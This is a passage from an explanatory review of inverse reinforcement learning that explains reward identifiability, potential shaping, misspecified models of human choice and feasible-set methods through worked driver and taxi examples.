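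Lighting the turning route in town one would work the same way. The driver would then take it on half of trips, while the turns-only model would still predict 12%. But somebody has to suspect that lighting matters before running that experiment.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for gaps in the demonstrations instead. A feature that a person consistently cares about should vary little between demonstrations, so the robot treats widely varying features as underspecified, explains in words what it is unsure about, and asks for demonstrations to resolve it. The robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random ones. Wide variation can also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, which is a good reason to ask. But the method checks only the features it has, and in town one the driver's avoidance of turns would look consistent.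 *Asking Smarter Questions* likewise assumes a list of candidate features is available.

### Demonstrations for a learner with limited features

A teacher who knows which features the learner lacks can plan around them. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much the gap could matter. Let the true weights w* have length 1, and let the learner see Aφ(s) instead of the full features φ(s), where A is a matrix that might simply delete some of them. The teaching risk is

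ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

This is the length of the part of w* that the learner can't see. If the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations in every feature it sees, then

|w*·μ(teacher) − w*·μ(learner)| ≤ ρ ‖μ(teacher) − μ(learner)‖

When the feature list is complete, ρ is 0 and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal reward holds again. When the driver cares only about lighting and the model records only turns, ρ is 1, its maximum. If the driver also disliked turns half as much as darkness, ρ would be 0.89.

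A learner that can't observe a relevant feature doesn't always learn best from optimal behaviour. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent must move left or right at every step, and the learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher moves to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. The learner can't distinguish this from alternating between the first two.

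| Teacher alternates between | Reward per step | Learner may alternate between | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 4 and 5 | 0.75 | Cells 1 and 2 | −0.75 |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 0.25 | Cells 2 and 3 | −0.25 |

Staying near the middle therefore limits the worst outcome. It doesn't improve the average, because a learner equally likely to choose either side averages zero in both rows.

Teaching the learner a new feature reduces the risk directly. For a car, this could mean installing another sensor. Haug and colleagues propose repeatedly adding whichever available feature lowers ρ the most. On simulated grids with 100 features, this consistently beat adding features at random and did almost as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's progress with every candidate. The bound is cautious, since learners often performed well even when ρ was fairly high.

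To calculate ρ, the teacher has to know both the true weights and which features the learner can observe. An engineer choosing a car's next sensor may know enough about both, but a driver who dislikes dark streets has no reason to suspect that the navigation system records only turns.

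## Does a good fit reveal what the person wants?

Even with a complete feature list and an unlimited number of trips by the driver, the data may not determine every weight. If every route across the river has a €3 toll, a toll weight of w multiplies each route's score and the normalising constant by exp(3w), so the route probabilities don't change. The observed and expected tolls are both €3 whatever the weight, so the gradient with respect to w is always zero.

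When tolls don't vary in the data, a fit with a penalty on large weights gives tolls a weight of exactly zero, because any other value adds to the penalty without improving the fit. This zero reflects a lack of evidence about tolls. A driver who didn't mind tolls would also get a weight near zero, but only trips with varying tolls could show that. Suppose the driver's true weight is −1 per euro and the city abolishes the toll on one of two otherwise equal bridges. The fitted model predicts that the driver will use the free bridge half the time, when the true figure is 95%. The same problem arises when people compare written answers. If they see only polite answers, their choices don't determine the weight on politeness.

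A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. If all the routes a driver can choose from have the same toll, the driver's choices can't reveal the weight on tolls. They also can't reveal the weight on metres climbed minus metres descended, because this difference is the same for all routes between the same two addresses, even if the routes cross very different hills.

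### Potential shaping

Altitude is an example of a potential, the function Φ in the ambiguity that Fu and colleagues had to work around in adversarial training. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step is called potential shaping. Without discounting, the added terms along a route sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is the same for every route between two places. With discounting, the argument uses the soft Bellman equations. Suppose shaping lowers the soft value V(s) of each state by Φ(s). Then

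Q′(s, a) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Q falls by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so V(s) also falls by Φ(s), as supposed, and the policy exp(Q − V) stays the same. Gleave and Toyer prove this for environments with random transitions as well.

Take a taxi driver who waits at either the station or the airport and chooses each hour whether to stay or switch. The discount factor is 0.5. Staying at the station has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. Now apply shaping with a potential of 0 at the station and 2 at the airport:

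| Place and action | Reward | Q | Shaped reward | Shaped Q | Probability, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, stay | 1 | 2.23 | 1 | 2.23 | 79% |
| Station, switch | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 21% |
| Airport, stay | 0 | 0.88 | −1 | −1.12 | 41% |
| Airport, switch | 0 | 1.23 | −2 | −0.77 | 59% |

Someone reading the original rewards would conclude that the driver likes waiting at the station, while someone reading the shaped ones would conclude that the driver dislikes the airport and especially dislikes leaving it. We could not tell which is right, however long we watched this driver.

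Cao and colleagues describe the whole range of possibilities. For any observed policy π that gives every action some probability, and any values v(s) one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward produces both:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where σ is the weight on entropy. The taxi driver's reward has four entries, but the policy supplies only two independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers. One of them is a harmless constant added to every reward. The other trades present reward against future reward. Setting v to zero everywhere gives r = σ log π, the reward of a driver who never looks ahead and simply likes doing whatever they do.

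Chance events add another ambiguity. If a tunnel is equally likely to be clear or jammed, a reward of +3 when clear and −1 when jammed has the same average as a reward of 1 every time, so a person's choices between routes can't show which rewards are correct.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier results showing that shaping and moving reward between chance outcomes are the only ambiguities under the causal-entropy model. They also show that neither changes how a reward ranks policies in the environment where the person acted. If the model of choice is right, any reward that fits perfectly is therefore safe to use in that environment.

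A good fit is enough for many purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. They believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Its users want a good route, so nobody has to interpret the parameters as preferences.

### Environments that settle the question

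The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose the road between the station and the airport closes, so that a driver who tries to switch ends up back where they started. The choice then no longer affects the future, so only the immediate rewards count. The original reward predicts that the driver stays 73% of the time at the station and 50% of the time at the airport, while the shaped reward predicts 50% at the station and 73% at the airport.

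These predictions assume that the learner stored one reward for each state and action. If it had stored the shaping formula, with the next state as an input, the potential terms would have adjusted to the closure and the predictions would still agree. But a learner that has only seen "switch" lead to the other rank has no data from which to infer the reward for a failed switch.

Watching the driver after the closure would therefore reveal which reward is right. Cao and colleagues prove a general version: two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. To state the condition, let w and w̃ be functions of the state, and put a tilde on everything that belongs to the second environment. The equation

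w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

must have no solutions except those in which w or w̃ is constant. The road closure passes this test. So does leaving the road open and changing the discount factor, which might happen if the driver's contract could now end at any time.

The theorem requires the same reward in both environments, and the learner must know σ, both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities. The theorem also allows that no reward fits both environments, which would suggest that one of these assumptions is wrong. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the reward.

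A deadline can take the place of a second environment. On the last choice before it, the driver has no future rewards to consider, so the choice probabilities reveal the immediate rewards, as they did after the road closed. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) work out when a deadline is enough to identify the reward. They assume that the deadline is known, the starting state is fixed, each action in a given state always has the same outcome, the reward doesn't change over time, and the person follows the maximum-entropy model.

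Under these assumptions, behaviour always determines the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant, a property called weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that behaviour also determines the reward of each separate state and action up to a constant. If every state and action can eventually lead to every other, the reward is strongly identifiable for some deadline exactly when there is a number of steps, T₀, after which the person could be in any state and taking any action. A deadline of at least 2T₀ steps is enough. For the taxi driver, T₀ is 2.

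The chessboard grid that fails Fu and colleagues' condition fails this one too. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white square changes the total reward of all trajectories with the same start and length by the same amount. As before, letting the person stay put removes the problem. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should build the maze so that the mouse can stay still. They also provide a fast test for whether an environment meets the condition.

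When actions have random outcomes, even the total reward of a trajectory can be impossible to recover. In one counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state could be worth 10 more than the others without affecting behaviour, because no action makes it more likely. Cao and colleagues extend the result for tasks with a fixed deadline to random environments, provided that different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits. Neither result applies directly to taxi trips, because they end at a chosen destination instead of a fixed time.

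### Strong feelings or steady choices

Even a second environment doesn't determine the scale of the reward. Doubling both σ and every reward doubles every Q and V, which leaves the policy exp((Q − V)/σ) unchanged. This is true in every environment, so the data can only determine the reward divided by σ. Cao and colleagues get a definite scale because they assume σ is known.

Suppose Ana's fitted weights are −2 per left turn and −0.5 per minute, and Ben's are −1 and −0.25. Each would drive up to four extra minutes to avoid a left turn, and that trade-off doesn't depend on σ. But Ana may dislike turns and delays twice as much as Ben does, or she may dislike them equally and choose more consistently. If they share a taxi and the navigation system adds up their fitted rewards, Ana's turns and delays count twice as much as Ben's in either case. Similarly, if Ben is less attentive in the evening,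 his evening trips will produce smaller weights even though his preferences haven't changed.

### Goals and errors

Everything so far assumes that people choose by the exponential rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals without that assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What a person does depends on a reward and on a planner. The planner is whatever process turns the reward into actions, including all the person's mistakes and biases.
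2. The most that observation can reveal is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation.
3. For any reward at all, some planner produces that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.
4. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
5. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair can be.
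6. If a sensible pair fits the policy, so does a pair with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. The second pair is about as simple as the first.

Take a driver who turns left at a junction on 27% of trips:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| −1 for a left turn | Tends to choose the better option |
| +1 for a left turn | Tends to choose the worse option |
| 0 for everything | Turns left on 27% of trips out of habit |
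| 1 for whatever the driver in fact does | Always chooses the best option |

All four rows fit perfectly. Unlike in the shaping problem, more environments can't separate them, because step 2 already assumes the observer knows how the driver behaves in every possible situation.

Step 5 measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running a pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows of the table need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to that minimum. This depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could use a single character for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to languages in which the basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short.

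They also argue that a sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to describe human biases precisely, including oddities such as the effect, found in one experiment, of the last digits of people's social security numbers on what they would pay for goods. That effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so choosing one account adds information that the policy doesn't contain. The claim about complexity is only a conjecture, but step 6 doesn't depend on it, and being unable to tell a reward from its opposite is already a serious problem.

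The danger is large in principle. Whatever policy a machine follows, under some reward consistent with the person's behaviour it falls short by at least half the greatest possible shortfall. In practice, everyone who fits a reward assumes something about the planner. The maximum-entropy model requires σ to be positive, which rules out the driver who tends to choose the worse option. By this argument, a good fit is no evidence that σ is positive, so the requirement needs some other justification.

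### What can fill the gap

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, would be sufficient to infer preferences. They cite work in which Owain Evans and others infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as failing to plan far ahead.

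Looking inside the decision process can also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see whether Alice based her estimate on the cards or on Bob's manner, we would know which reward she had, provided we understood correctly what each part of the process represented.

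A task with a known goal provides another kind of evidence. Suppose a driver earns a bonus for speed, and we know that taking the faster of two routes is worth 1 more to them. If they take the slower one 27% of the time, we can conclude that they tend to choose the better option and that σ is 1. We could then use these results to interpret their other trips and determine both the sign and the scale of the weights. This assumes that they make the same kind of mistakes when they aren't being paid, which would be false if they concentrate harder for money.

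### Wrong models that do no harm

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer for unlimited data. Let f be the rule the learner assumes the person follows, and g the rule the person actually follows. If the true reward is R, the learner finds some reward R̂ with f(R̂) = g(R). The error is harmless if R̂ is always equivalent to R. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way.

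Provided that f would lead to an equivalent reward if it were correct, they prove that a wrong f is harmless exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R))

for some transformation t that always turns a reward into an equivalent one. In other words, the person has to behave as the assumed rule would predict for an equivalent reward. A wrong value of σ passes this test. A person with σ = 2 behaves exactly like a person with σ = 1 and half the reward, and halving a reward leaves its ranking of policies unchanged.

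A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the reverse of a person's preference. Suppose a driver can take a break now, worth 1, or a better one in two hours, worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.5 per hour, the later break is worth 0.75 at the moment of choice, and the driver waits for it 44% of the time. A learner that knows the value of the immediate break but assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer that the later one is worth 0.93 instead of 3. If it could provide either break at once, it would choose the one the driver likes less.

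The 2022 analysis counts two rewards as either equivalent or not. In a 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards are. They remove the effects of shaping and of moving reward between chance outcomes, rescale each reward to length 1, and halve the distance between the results. The measure is 0 only if the rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 if they are exact opposites. They find that, by this measure, very mild errors in the assumed rule can lead to very large errors in the reward.

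A driver who is almost evenly split shows how this can happen. With a weight of −0.01, they turn left on 49.75% of trips. If a quirk that the rule leaves out raises this to 50.25%, the fitted weight becomes +0.01, and the distance from the truth is 1. The wrong sign can matter even though both weights are tiny. The scale is unknown, so the driver may have a strong preference but choose very inconsistently.

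### Returning a set of rewards

Another response is to give up on a single reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs, and keep every reward that respects all the limits. Let dₖ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends on each state and action. A reward r is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

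(best achievable r·d) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ

where εₖ is the declared limit. This replaces the exponential rule with a much weaker assumption about the person. If the limits are correct, the true reward is always in the set, and each new demonstrator can only make the set smaller.

For the driver who turns left on 27% of trips, the limit on the shortfall determines which weights are possible. Suppose the weight on left turns is either −1 or +1. If it is −1, the driver would earn the most reward by never turning left, and falls short of that by 0.27. If it is +1, the driver would earn the most by always turning left, and falls short by 0.73. A limit of 0.5 therefore allows only the negative weight, 0.8 allows both, and 0.2 allows neither.

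The set can also contain useless rewards, such as a constant reward, which satisfies every limit because it makes all behaviour equally good. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore pick the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be worse. They prove that the feasible set can come close to the right one even without a near-optimal demonstrator, if the demonstrators' different strengths rule out enough wrong rewards. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy fit keeps a large error while the proven bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

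They compared the methods on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which carries a traveller to another square. A demonstrator either knew how to use a given portal or planned as though it weren't there. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The score is how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

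| Demonstrators | Number | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

When each of the 20 demonstrators knows only one portal, 19 of them ignore any given portal because they don't know about it. A maximum-entropy fit to the pooled data treats this ignorance as a preference, and adding more demonstrators hardly helps.

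They found a similar gap when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The feasible-set method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

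These tests favor the new method because programs generated the demonstrations and the mistakes came from ignorance, which the exponential rule doesn't describe. The maximum-entropy baseline also used a fixed consistency of 1 for every demonstrator on the grid. The results are good evidence that pooling can fail badly when people lack different pieces of knowledge, but they don't show which method would do better on human demonstrations that mix ignorance, habit and carelessness.

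The limits must come from outside the demonstrations. When nobody knows them, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That works for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer, but checking performance on a driver's route preferences would require already knowing what the driver wants, or asking.
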